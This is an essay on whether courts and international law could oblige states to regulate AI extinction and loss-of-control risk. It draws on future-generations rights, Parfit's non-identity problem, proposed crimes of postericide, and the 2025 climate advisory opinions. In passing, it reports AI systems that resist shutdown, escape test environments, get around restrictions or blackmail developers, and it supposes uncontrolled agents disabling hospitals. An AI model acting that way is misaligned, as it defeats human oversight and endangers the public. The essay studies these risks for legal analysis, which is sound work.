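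The 2023 survey suggests that most researchers do not rule out the two outcomes taken together. It does not show what they think of extinction alone, and neither does the September brief, which groups extinction with marginalisation. But the brief records that experts disagree, which is more than the collider complainant had.

A warning about loss of control would therefore probably count as coherent under the German test. A warning about extinction might too, because scientists discuss it and their reasons for not ruling it out go beyond a lack of disproof, but a cautious judge could find that its last steps are still speculation. However, the test protects life and health, so it fits extinction better than loss of control, for which the evidence is stronger. Claimants would do better to argue that loss of control could cause deaths on a smaller scale, for example if uncontrolled agents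 disabled hospitals or a power grid. That argument relies on fewer unproven steps, and the judges already demand early action where many people might die.

A coherent warning would oblige the state to use the available knowledge and have experts assess the danger, but it would not decide the case. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess the leading models. A government that has never tried to find such experts would struggle to show that it had investigated the danger at all.

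## Rights of people not yet born

A court that accepts that AI could cause extinction still has to decide whose rights the danger affects. Suppose AI kills everyone in 2060. A girl who is ten today would die in her forties, and a boy born in 2040 would die at about twenty. The girl already has rights, and the boy will exist, even though nobody can name him yet. The children who would have been born in 2080 are the hardest case because they would never exist.

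Courts in climate cases have been cautious about recognizing rights for people not yet born. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that this duty gives them no individual rights. The European Court of Human Rights limited its ruling to the rights of people alive now. The Supreme Court of the Philippines had gone further in a 1993 logging case, when it allowed children to sue on behalf of generations not yet born.

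### Children who sued for later generations

In 1990 more than forty Filipino children and their parents sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make the government cancel all timber licences and grant no new ones. According to their complaint, the licences covered 3.89 million hectares, although the country had only about 850,000 hectares of old-growth rainforest left. A lower court dismissed the case.

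In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court reinstated a lawsuit brought by children. The judges had "no difficulty in ruling" that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for the generations to come. They reasoned that each generation owes it to the next to preserve nature, and that children who defend their own right to a sound environment also fulfil this obligation. That right came from the country's constitution, which promises people "a balanced and healthful ecology".

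The Philippine law professor Dante Gatmaytan argued in *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that the passage on later generations decided little. The children had rights of their own, so the court could have heard the case and reached the same result without mentioning the unborn. The judgment also sent the case back to the lower court without cancelling any licences, and the plaintiffs did not pursue it to a final decision. Gatmaytan seems right about the law, but the ruling has mattered more as an example to lawyers in other countries.

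Justice Marvic Leonen of the same court later wanted to abandon the precedent or limit it severely. In a separate opinion in *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), a case about an American warship that ran aground on a Philippine reef, he worried that a judgment might bind later generations who had never chosen the people speaking for them. He would have allowed such suits only under strict conditions, including that nobody in the represented group had conflicting interests and that an imminent catastrophe made immediate protection necessary.

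The judges in *Oposa* feared for generations who would inherit "nothing but parched earth incapable of sustaining life", but they assumed that those generations would exist. The ruling could help a lawyer who wants to speak for a child born in 2040, but it does not cover children who will never exist.

### The Maastricht Principles

Thirty years after *Oposa*, Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) set out what the rights of future generations might contain. Their *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* lists 36 principles and took nearly six years of work. The seven drafters were human rights specialists. The 58 people who endorsed the published text, including serving United Nations rapporteurs and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, all signed in a personal capacity.

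The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind states. Maastricht University, whose human rights centre hosted the adoption, calls them an expert opinion. *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, a page from Ararteko, the Basque ombudsman, calls them soft law, meaning a text that is not binding but may influence how judges interpret binding law.

The drafters say that they clarify existing law and also offer a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. A judge cannot tell from the Principles alone whether a given sentence states existing law or how the drafters hope it will develop. The supporting sources are in a separate work of some 250 pages, the *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025).

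Unlike the texts behind the climate judgments, the Principles mention AI. Under Principle 17, a state violates the rights of future generations if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment of human rights. Weapons of mass destruction come next in the Principle's list of violations. Principle 17 concerns the state's own conduct, so it does not directly cover private AI companies. A claim about those companies would have to rely on Principle 19, which requires states to regulate private conduct that will foreseeably impair future people's rights, and to control or ban research that poses a substantial risk to them.

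Principle 9 would help a claimant most. It calls for strong precaution, particularly where conduct threatens the Earth's ability to sustain human life. Whoever wants to engage in the conduct bears the burden of proof, which grows with the scale and permanence of the threat. This is nearly the reverse of the German collider decision, in which the complainant had to present a coherent warning before the state had to answer it. A court that followed Principle 9 would require an AI company or its government to show that the technology was safe.

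None of the 36 principles deals with extinction as such. They define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist" and will inherit the Earth. This seems to exclude the largest group of extinction's victims, the people who would never be born. If everyone dies in 2060, children who would have been born in 2080 do not meet the definition. The preamble describes human generations as an unbroken continuum, which assumes that extinction will not happen.

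The Principles apply better to loss of control. Principle 5 gives future generations every human right, including self-determination. If AI systems came to run the world, people born afterward would hold a right that earlier generations had given away.

### The dispute among lawyers

Stephen Humphreys, a professor at the London School of Economics, criticized this way of thinking in *Against Future Generations* (2022). He argued that talk of future generations distracts from people whom climate change is already harming, many of them young and poor. Future people are also an abstraction, so anyone can claim to speak for them without being contradicted.

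Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, one of the Maastricht drafters, replied with two co-authors in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023). They argued that concern for future people need not compete with justice for the living, and that it is long established in legal traditions outside Europe. Principle 7 of the Maastricht Principles already addresses part of Humphreys' complaint by obliging states to remedy rights violations among people alive now, partly so that the damage does not pass to later generations.

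Humphreys' worry about representation is harder to answer. The drafters want ombudspersons, guardians or reserved seats in parliament, but future people cannot dismiss a representative who misreads their wishes. The problem is worst for disputed choices, such as whether to accept slower medical research in exchange for safer AI. It is much smaller for a claim not to be killed, since almost anyone would object to being killed.

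### Interests, but no right to be born

The philosophical case for such rights owes much to *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), in which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what sort of being can have a right. People have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but it cannot have rights because it has no wishes or aims, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Feinberg concluded that the beings who can have rights are exactly those who have, or can have, interests.

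The law already protects some interests of people who are not yet born. A man can leave property to his unborn child, and the law keeps it for the child, but the gift lapses if the child dies before birth. Feinberg thought the rights of future generations worked in the same way. People living five centuries from now will need fertile soil and clean air, and what we do today can damage both. Their rights do not depend on our knowing who they are, just as we must not throw bombs at vague shapes in the distance if we know that they are people.

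These rights depend on the people coming into existence. A person who does not exist has no present interest in being born, so Feinberg saw no basis for a right to be born. He considered a case in which all human beings freely agree to have no more children and the species dies out within decades. He thought this would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but would violate nobody's rights.

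This conclusion does little to excuse a reckless AI developer. In the example everyone agrees and nobody is killed, whereas extinction by AI would kill billions of people who had not agreed to it. Under Feinberg's argument, the children of 2080 would not be victims, but the girl and the boy still would be.

### Parfit's risky policy

The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a difficulty that affects even future people who will certainly exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he imagined a community choosing between two energy policies, both safe for two centuries. The community chooses the riskier one, which gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

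The two policies lead to different people being born, so it is less obvious than it seems that the choice harms the victims. Depending on the policy, people take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times, and a child conceived a month later grows from different cells and is a different child. Parfit pointed out that a British miners' strike in 1974 ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two hundred years, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

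A woman who dies in the catastrophe at forty after a good life would never have existed under the safe policy. Forty good years are not worse for her than no life at all, so the risky policy was not worse for her. The same is true of every other victim, so the community's choice was worse for nobody, even though it caused thousands of deaths.

This is the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that three plausible beliefs cannot all be true. The first is that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The second is that giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life does not make them worse off if the alternative was no life. The third is that choices like the risky policy are wrong. Most philosophers reject the first belief.

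Courts would find it hard to give up the idea that an act must harm someone to be wrong, because claimants normally have to show that the defendant harmed them. This requirement causes difficulty in "wrongful life" cases, where a child sues a doctor who failed to warn the parents about a genetic disorder. With a proper warning, the parents would have had a different child or none. If the claimant's life is worth living, it is hard to say that the doctor's mistake harmed them.

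Parfit denied that a wrong needs a victim. He compared two medical programmes, each of which would result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with a disability. One would treat women during pregnancy, so the same children would be born healthy. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children would be born. He was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the first would benefit any particular child.

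Parfit's principle was that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if they are worse off than the people who might have lived instead. This explains what is wrong with the risky policy, but it does not apply to extinction, where one outcome contains billions of later lives and the other contains none. Parfit thought a wider principle was needed to cover such cases, but said he was not sure what it was.

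Another legal defence of future people's rights holds that people have rights as examples of a type. This is the leading account, according to Herstein, a lawyer writing in an American law review. A law that entitles every tenant to a safe staircase protects whoever rents the flat, and the landlord cannot object that a different tenant would have moved in if the staircase had been safe. In the same way, whoever lives in 2100 might have a right to safe surroundings. This account works well for people born after humans lose control of AI, but it doesn't cover extinction, because once everyone has died, no one is left who fits the type.

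### Can extinction be wrong without a victim?

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considered four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She assessed these under contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. She concluded that only the pain, death and trauma counted, because they affect actual people.

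Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that people who are never born have no claim. If they did have one, extinction would violate the rights of an enormous number of people. But it would then be hard to explain why a couple who decide against a third child do not wrong that child. A judge would want a clear explanation before accepting that such a claim exists.

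Other philosophers think extinction would be terrible even if it wronged nobody beyond those it killed. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them, which some philosophers think matters because of the number of good lives that could still follow. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only the second war ends all future experience and progress.

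Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has a value of its own, which gives us a reason to keep it going. This reason resembles the one for preserving the Taj Mahal and does not appeal to the interests of people who will never exist. In legal terms, it would support an objective duty but not an individual right.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler comes closer to giving a living claimant a usable argument. He asked how people would feel if they knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their own death. Many would probably lose interest in what they were doing, from cancer research to much more ordinary activities, because much of what we value depends on others living after us. On this view, even people who die before extinction lose something because of it. No court has recognised such an interest, and a judge might fear that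 doing so would allow anyone to sue over anything that made the future look bleak.

### A crime that needs no claimant

Criminal law can deal more easily with the lack of a living claimant, since a prosecutor acts for the public. McKinnon's *Endangering Humanity* (2017) proposed an international crime of postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

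The police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody, because drunk driving is a dangerous type of conduct. Similarly, under the proposed crime of endangerment, a prosecutor would only have to show that the accused had created or worsened an "extinction mechanism", a process that could quickly reduce or wipe out the human population. International criminal law currently has no comparable crime.

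McKinnon based the crime on human security, meaning reliable access to the basic goods people need, rather than on the lives of people who would never be born. Security depends on future prospects as well as present conditions, since being safe from violence today is worth little to someone who does not expect to be safe tomorrow. A process leading towards extinction therefore damages the security of people alive now.

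She also preferred to treat this security as a public good that everyone's rights depend on, rather than as an individual right against every other person. If most people freely stopped having children, humanity would eventually come close to extinction, and such a right might then imply a duty to have children.

McKinnon's proposal also faces a problem that defeated individual applicants in Strasbourg, because extinction threatens everyone alike. The philosopher Larry May held that an international crime must target people as members of a particular group, such as a religion. Under this theory, an attack on all of humanity might not qualify, because its victims have nothing in common except being human. McKinnon rejected this part of May's theory, and it would be strange if killing a tenth of humanity were an international crime but killing everyone were not.

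She offered two accounts of whom the offender wrongs. Present people might be answerable to future people as fellow members of one human community. Or they might be answerable to each other, because people who share a world owe each other the preservation of just institutions, in which case the offender can wrong someone even if the unborn are not victims.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a related crime, omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. It would apply to a cult that released a pathogen to kill everyone, but hardly to a company that hoped its AI would be safe. To cover AI risk, such a crime must therefore include recklessness, as McKinnon's does.

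To be reckless, the accused must know about the danger and take it anyway. An executive who had publicly put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger. The risk is that executives would stop making such statements. McKinnon shared this concern, and warned that powerful people might hide what they were doing and so make the danger worse. She left open how to assign blame within large organisations, what excuses to allow and how to punish offenders.

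Proof would be another obstacle. McKinnon followed the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks that exact probabilities don't matter when the possible loss is massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the danger passes a minimum level of likelihood. A danger passes that minimum only if people understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up. In 2017 she listed AI among the dangers for which there was far less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change. The evidence on loss of control has grown since then, but how it would lead to extinction remains poorly understood, so a prosecutor today would probably struggle to prove a case.

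### The claimants an extinction case needs

No court has ruled on these approaches for AI, so choosing between them is a matter of inference. A claim for the children of 2080 is the most ambitious and has the least support, because *Oposa* assumes that later generations will exist, the Maastricht Principles define them as generations that will exist, and Feinberg gives a good reason to define them that way.

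A claim for the boy born in 2040 is more plausible, since he will exist and AI will kill him. But a government could raise the non-identity problem in its defense. A permissive AI policy changes people's jobs and lives, so he might never have been born under a stricter one. The government could say that it gave him twenty good years. This is a terrible thing to say to someone, and a claimant could answer that rights belong to types of people, but would be better off avoiding the argument.

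This problem does not arise for the ten-year-old girl, because she exists whatever parliament decides. A policy that leads to her death at 44 is plainly worse for her than one that does not. An extinction claim can therefore rest solely on the ordinary right to life of people alive today, provided that the danger is likely to arrive within their lifetimes. This condition is easy to meet for AI, because most warnings concern the coming years and decades, but it would be harder to meet for a danger expected in 150 years.

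Leaving out the unborn would barely weaken such a claim. The deaths of eight billion people already count as harm on an apocalyptic scale under the German collider decision, and the court has no stricter standard for a trillion deaths. Adding the unborn also would not solve the girl's main difficulties, which are proving the danger and, in Strasbourg, showing that it affects her more than other people.

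Future people would matter more if the living stood to gain from taking the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government allowed a project with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone because it expected the project to prevent most deaths from disease ten years sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so the government might claim to save several hundred million lives, against an expected loss of 160 million. An elderly person with cancer might want to take that gamble. If judges considered only people alive today, the right to life would support both allowing the project and stopping it. An objective duty to future generations, like the one the German court recognised, could then tip the balance towards caution without anyone having to prove that a person who is never born has rights.

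## The 2025 advisory opinions and the right-to-life argument for AI

In 2025 the International Court of Justice and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights each gave an advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from governments or an international body, so the judges can explain what the law requires of states without finding that a particular state has broken it. Advisory opinions are not binding as judgments are, but the legal publisher Lexxion notes that they carry weight, especially in the Americas, where national authorities must consider the Inter-American Court's reading of the law.

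A few months before the two opinions, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argued that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction by AI. Neither opinion is about AI, but they support parts of this argument and weaken others.

### The duty to prevent harm

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the consequences are if they fail. The judges answered on 23 July 2025 and were unanimous on every point. The official text is the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

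The judges found that states have duties under the climate treaties and another under customary international law, the general practice that states accept as law. The customary duty is to prevent activities on a state's territory from causing significant harm to the environment elsewhere. It goes back to a 1941 arbitration about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The judges applied it to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage like the smelter's (paragraph 134).

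A state must act once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. The judges consider how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, including in the long term, and the state must do more as either increases (paragraph 275). This resembles the sliding scale in the German nuclear cases.

The state must act with due diligence. It has to use all the means at its disposal, but it does not break the rule just because harm occurs anyway. Paragraphs 280 to 299 describe what this involves:

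- laws that regulate public and private operators, with monitoring and enforcement
- an active search for the scientific information needed to judge the danger
- attention to international standards, including non-binding ones
- precaution where the science is uncertain
- an assessment of the risks of significant projects
- notice to other states, and consultation with them, where this is necessary to prevent harm.

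States with more money and stronger institutions must do more. The judges called the standard for the climate "stringent", partly because science has established the risk beyond dispute (paragraphs 137 and 138). A court could not find that the risk of extinction by AI is beyond dispute, so it might apply the same duty less strictly.

### Responsibility when many states contribute

The court found that an injured state can hold each state that has broken its duties responsible without pursuing all the others. Some governments had argued that no single state can be held responsible for a problem that all states cause. The judges replied that the wrongful act is a state's failure to take appropriate action, rather than the emissions themselves. A state can fail in this way by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, for example. If a private company produces the emissions, the state is responsible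 for its own failure to regulate that company (paragraph 428).

The judges also found that a state can breach its duty before anyone proves that it caused harm. Causation matters only when someone claims reparation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury (paragraph 436). This would be useful in an extinction case, where nobody could claim compensation afterwards and the claimant would instead ask the state to stop breaching its duty.

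States owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, since all states have an interest in shared goods such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Even a state that has suffered no injury can therefore demand that another state comply, though it cannot claim compensation for itself (paragraphs 440 to 443).

### Later generations and an "existential problem"

The judges described the present generation as trustees who must pass on dignified living conditions to later ones. But they said equity between generations can only guide the interpretation of existing rules, not displace them (paragraph 157). Governments must give due regard to future people's interests when they make climate policy, but the court did not say that those people hold enforceable rights.

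The judges also found that climate change can impair the rights to life, health and home, and that human rights law requires states to take measures against it, which may include regulating companies. They left open when a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory (paragraph 402), the question on which the Portuguese applicants lost in Strasbourg.

In their closing remarks, the judges called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life" (paragraph 456) and admitted that law has a limited role in solving it. The court's president, Iwasawa Yuji, spoke of an "urgent and existential threat", according to *Climate*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. These words are less useful to a lawyer than they sound, because the judges derived no special rule for existential dangers from either phrase.

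### Irreversible damage in the Inter-American opinion

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what the climate emergency requires of states. The court answered in *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), dated 29 May and published in July. It recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment (JURIST, *Inter-American court affirms legal right to a healthy climate*, 2025). It also set an enhanced standard of due diligence, as Rosa Celorio explains in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025).

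Irreversible harm was central to the opinion. Relying on the IPCC, the judges warned that warming above 1.5°C could set off tipping points with irreversible effects (paragraph 197), according to *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), a summary by the human rights organisation CEJIL. They held that a peremptory norm forbids human conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. No state may set aside a peremptory norm, even by treaty. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. Two months later, the International Court of Justice described states' climate duties as owed to everyone, but not as peremptory.

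The Inter-American judges also held that the right to a healthy climate has a collective side, which protects present and future generations. This goes further than the German court's objective duty, because the right itself covers future generations. But a collective right does not give an individual right to a child who will be born in 2040.

The ban on irreversible damage, which no government can set aside, protects the ecosystem, so it fits a case about human extinction less well than it seems to. If an AI system released a pathogen that killed every human being, forests and oceans might survive. The ban would more clearly cover a system that ruined the biosphere by filling the land with factories. A lawyer could argue that it would be absurd to forbid the destruction of the ecosystem absolutely but not the killing of everyone in it. Judges might sympathise, but a norm becomes peremptory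 only if the international community as a whole accepts it as such, and states have accepted no such norm on AI. The United States has also never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the court could not hear a case against it.

### How Druzin and colleagues reach AI

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, states may not postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" just because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and no longer applies only to the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to prevent foreseeable deaths even if these are not imminent. They conclude that states must regulate AI now, although scientists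 disagree about the danger.

The paper distinguishes risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute, and it puts extinction by AI in the last group. It compares this situation to the climate negotiations of 1991, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was weaker. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said then that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

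The article was finished in March 2025, before either advisory opinion, and its figures on expert concern come from 2022. It reports that over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent or higher. This seems to combine two surveys with different participants. The later survey and the UN panel's findings would now give the argument a better factual basis, though they would not settle the disagreement among scientists.

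### Does precaution apply outside environmental law?

Druzin and colleagues give some good examples of the precautionary principle in law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments provisionally restrict food imports when scientific evidence is insufficient. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also refer to precaution. In a 2002 case about slimming drugs, the General Court of the European Union held that the principle protects health and consumer safety as well as the environment, although the drug companies won the case. Druzin and colleagues add that the principle was always about people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

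Their footnotes also cite evidence against their position. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. In a 1998 dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body found that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general international law.

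The International Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle to the climate, and nobody had asked it about other fields. The principle's extension to health is well established in European Union law but less secure elsewhere. Even in EU law, the examples are foods, medicines and chemicals, which scientists can test for harm in familiar ways. Applying the principle to a disputed danger from software would be a larger step. A claimant would find it easier to invoke the principle against an AI danger that works through the environment, such as an engineered organism that escapes.

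### Must states take precautions, or may they?

On a weak reading, precaution permits regulation but does not require it. James Crawford, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, described it in a 2019 textbook as a possible justification for acting on an uncertain risk. WTO law gives governments similar discretion. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. Such permission would help a state defend existing restrictions on dangerous AI against a trade complaint, but it would not help a citizen whose government had done nothing.

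Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 opinion about states that sponsor deep-seabed mining to show that precaution can also impose duties on states. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". They also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold mine that used cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private and family life because the authorities had neither properly assessed the mine's risks nor informed the people nearby.

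The International Court of Justice has since agreed with the seabed opinion (paragraph 294 of the United Nations text). This helps the argument about AI more than anything else in either 2025 opinion, because "plausible indications" is a low threshold. Reports of AI systems that resist shutdown and get around restrictions would probably meet it.

But the same judges held that precaution guides the interpretation of other duties and is not a standalone obligation within the climate treaties (paragraph 178). They took the same approach to the customary duty to prevent harm. A claimant therefore has to identify another duty that precaution makes stricter, rather than simply accuse a state of violating the precautionary principle. For AI, that duty would most naturally be the right to life. This holding undermines the paper's broad statement that the principle itself obliges states to regulate,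 but it fits the structure of the paper's human rights argument quite well.

Disregarding a risk is also different from failing to remove it. If a government pays experts to test the leading models and acts on what they find, it has taken the warnings seriously, even if its rules turn out to be too weak.

On the strongest reading, the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so companies may not sell an AI system until they have shown it is safe. The paper finds this logical because developers hold most of the information. The point comes from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. But the paper concedes that this reading lacks enough international support. In its 2010 judgment on a pulp mill in Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

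### Deaths that are foreseeable but not imminent

The next step is to show that the right to life covers distant dangers. Courts have often required a more immediate danger. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The neighbours of the Mühleberg nuclear plant lost their case because they could not show imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues think this approach makes human rights law of little use against grave but uncertain dangers.

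The right-to-life argument for AI relies mainly on General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 interpretation of the right to life. The committee says states must act against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. It lists dangers as varied as traffic accidents, disease and hunger. It also endorsed precaution, but only in a passage about the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. A general comment is persuasive but does not bind states as the treaty it interprets does.

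*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) supports the right-to-life argument less than it first appears to. Eight people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas. The paper cites the case because the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years in the future. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, reasoning that this period left Australia time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, move them. A government facing a claim about AI could also argue that it still has time to act. The committee did find violations of the rights to home and family life and to the islanders' culture, and the International Court of Justice cited the case for the right to home.

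The European cases concern disasters that had already happened. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip buried the houses below, two years after experts had warned of the danger. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), mudslides struck a town after the authorities had failed to repair a dam built to protect it. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate dangerous activities and protect people from known natural hazards. Druzin and colleagues infer from *Budayeva* that the danger need not come from a person, so the state's duty would cover an AI system outside human control.

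That inference is convincing, but the two cases do little to support precaution. The authorities had ignored specific warnings about familiar dangers, since methane was known to explode and mud had come down the valley before. The cases would apply better to an AI company that ignored a failed safety test than to a forecast of extinction.

If the duty applies, the state must assess the dangers of AI and regulate the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of AI systems. It must also investigate and prosecute those responsible for deaths. The authors leave the content of the rules to others. They add that, for projects a state runs itself, no scientific or military aim could justify losing control of a technology and causing extinction. The state would have to reconsider any such project that could not be made compatible with the right to life.

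The right-to-life argument offers little to people who survive a loss of control over AI. Druzin and colleagues compare four futures, depending on whether AI shares human goals and whether people can control it. They consider an uncontrollable but benevolent AI far from ideal, since it would largely strip humanity of its agency, but not catastrophic. A voter relying on the German euro rulings might consider that loss of agency much more serious.

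### Do costs and lost benefits count?

The law professor John McGinnis thinks there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that AI is certain to bring large benefits, whereas experts do not agree that it threatens humanity's survival. Regulation would delay the benefits, so he thinks governments should wait until they know more. He draws on *Laws of Fear*, a 2005 book in which Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle as paralysing, because inaction can also be dangerous and a ban on every risk would therefore rule out every option.

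Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for this kind of danger. For possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" with a large margin of safety. Under this principle, regulators look for the least expensive way to achieve that margin, but they don't first have to prove that the benefits exceed the costs. The Rio Declaration also refers to cost-effective measures, and cost-effectiveness is a different test from weighing all costs against all benefits.

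They are right that McGinnis cannot simply claim Sunstein for his side. But cost-effectiveness only helps a government choose between ways of reaching the same goal. If two tests would detect the same dangerous behaviour and one costs a tenth as much, the government should choose the cheaper one. It cannot use that comparison to decide whether to ban a system that might also cure diseases, because a ban and a test aim at different levels of safety.

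The right to life does not remove the difficulty, because the lost benefits can include saved lives. The paper itself notes that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encourages states to use AI against disease outbreaks. If a powerful system might prevent a terrible pandemic, a margin of safety could be an argument for building it as well as against building it.

How much this matters depends on what the claimant wants. Independent tests, incident reports and a few government experts cost little compared with the possible loss, and they need not delay medical research for long. McGinnis advises waiting for better knowledge, but governments would get that knowledge through these measures, so his objection to them is weak. It is much stronger against an indefinite ban.

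### Volker Türk's warning

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk (2026), said in *HRC63*, his opening speech to a session of the UN Human Rights Council, that he shared the worry of people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considered a system too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late.

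Türk asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and closer industry cooperation on security, and said he would write to AI companies within days. He placed all this under "threats to our rights that are unfamiliar, even unprecedented", so he treated existential risk as a matter of human rights and not only of technology policy.

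His emphasis had changed within a few months. In *UN rights chief*, a UN News report from an AI summit in India that February, Sharma (2026) listed inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid expansion. His office has also recommended independent risk assessments and more cooperation on dangers that cross borders, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

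The speech is not binding. Türk did not say that any state had violated the right to life, and he cited industry insiders rather than offering evidence of his own. He also has limited influence over the governments that matter most. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reported that he had won his second term that July against opposition from Washington and Moscow. That opposition came before the speech, so it was not a response to the warning. A claimant could still use the speech for the narrow purpose of showing that the danger was foreseeable, which a government represented in that hall would find hard to deny later.

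### An AI case between states

Neither court has applied its reasoning to AI, so the rest is inference. Suppose a small island state believes that a company abroad is about to build a system that nobody can control. Its citizens could not vote for stricter rules in the company's country, and under *Duarte Agostinho* they probably could not rely on the European Convention against a foreign government. The Inter-American Court, however, held in a 2017 opinion that Druzin and colleagues cite that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the harmful activity takes place on its territory.

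The island's government might bring a claim itself. The duty to prevent environmental harm would cover only some AI disasters, but the International Court of Justice also referred to a broader rule from its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. Under that rule, a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The island could argue that this covers a company whose AI system kills people abroad. The word "knowingly" would be the main difficulty, since the host government could say it knew of a disputed risk but not of an unlawful act.

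Causation would again be easier to show than for the climate, because a single company might build the system. But the host government would still say that a rival elsewhere will build it anyway. The climate judges partly answered this argument by linking prevention with cooperation, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little (paragraph 141). They required states to make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, though not to conclude new treaties (paragraph 304). Under a similar duty for AI, a government could not use the race between countries as an excuse while refusing to discuss how to slow it.

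A claim based on loss of control might fare better in a case between states than in an individual complaint. The International Court of Justice has long held that states owe the whole international community a duty to respect peoples' right to self-determination. Since that right belongs to peoples, a government could raise it more easily than an individual voter could. The government would have to persuade the judges that a right developed in response to colonial rule and foreign occupation also protects people from AI systems that no state controls.

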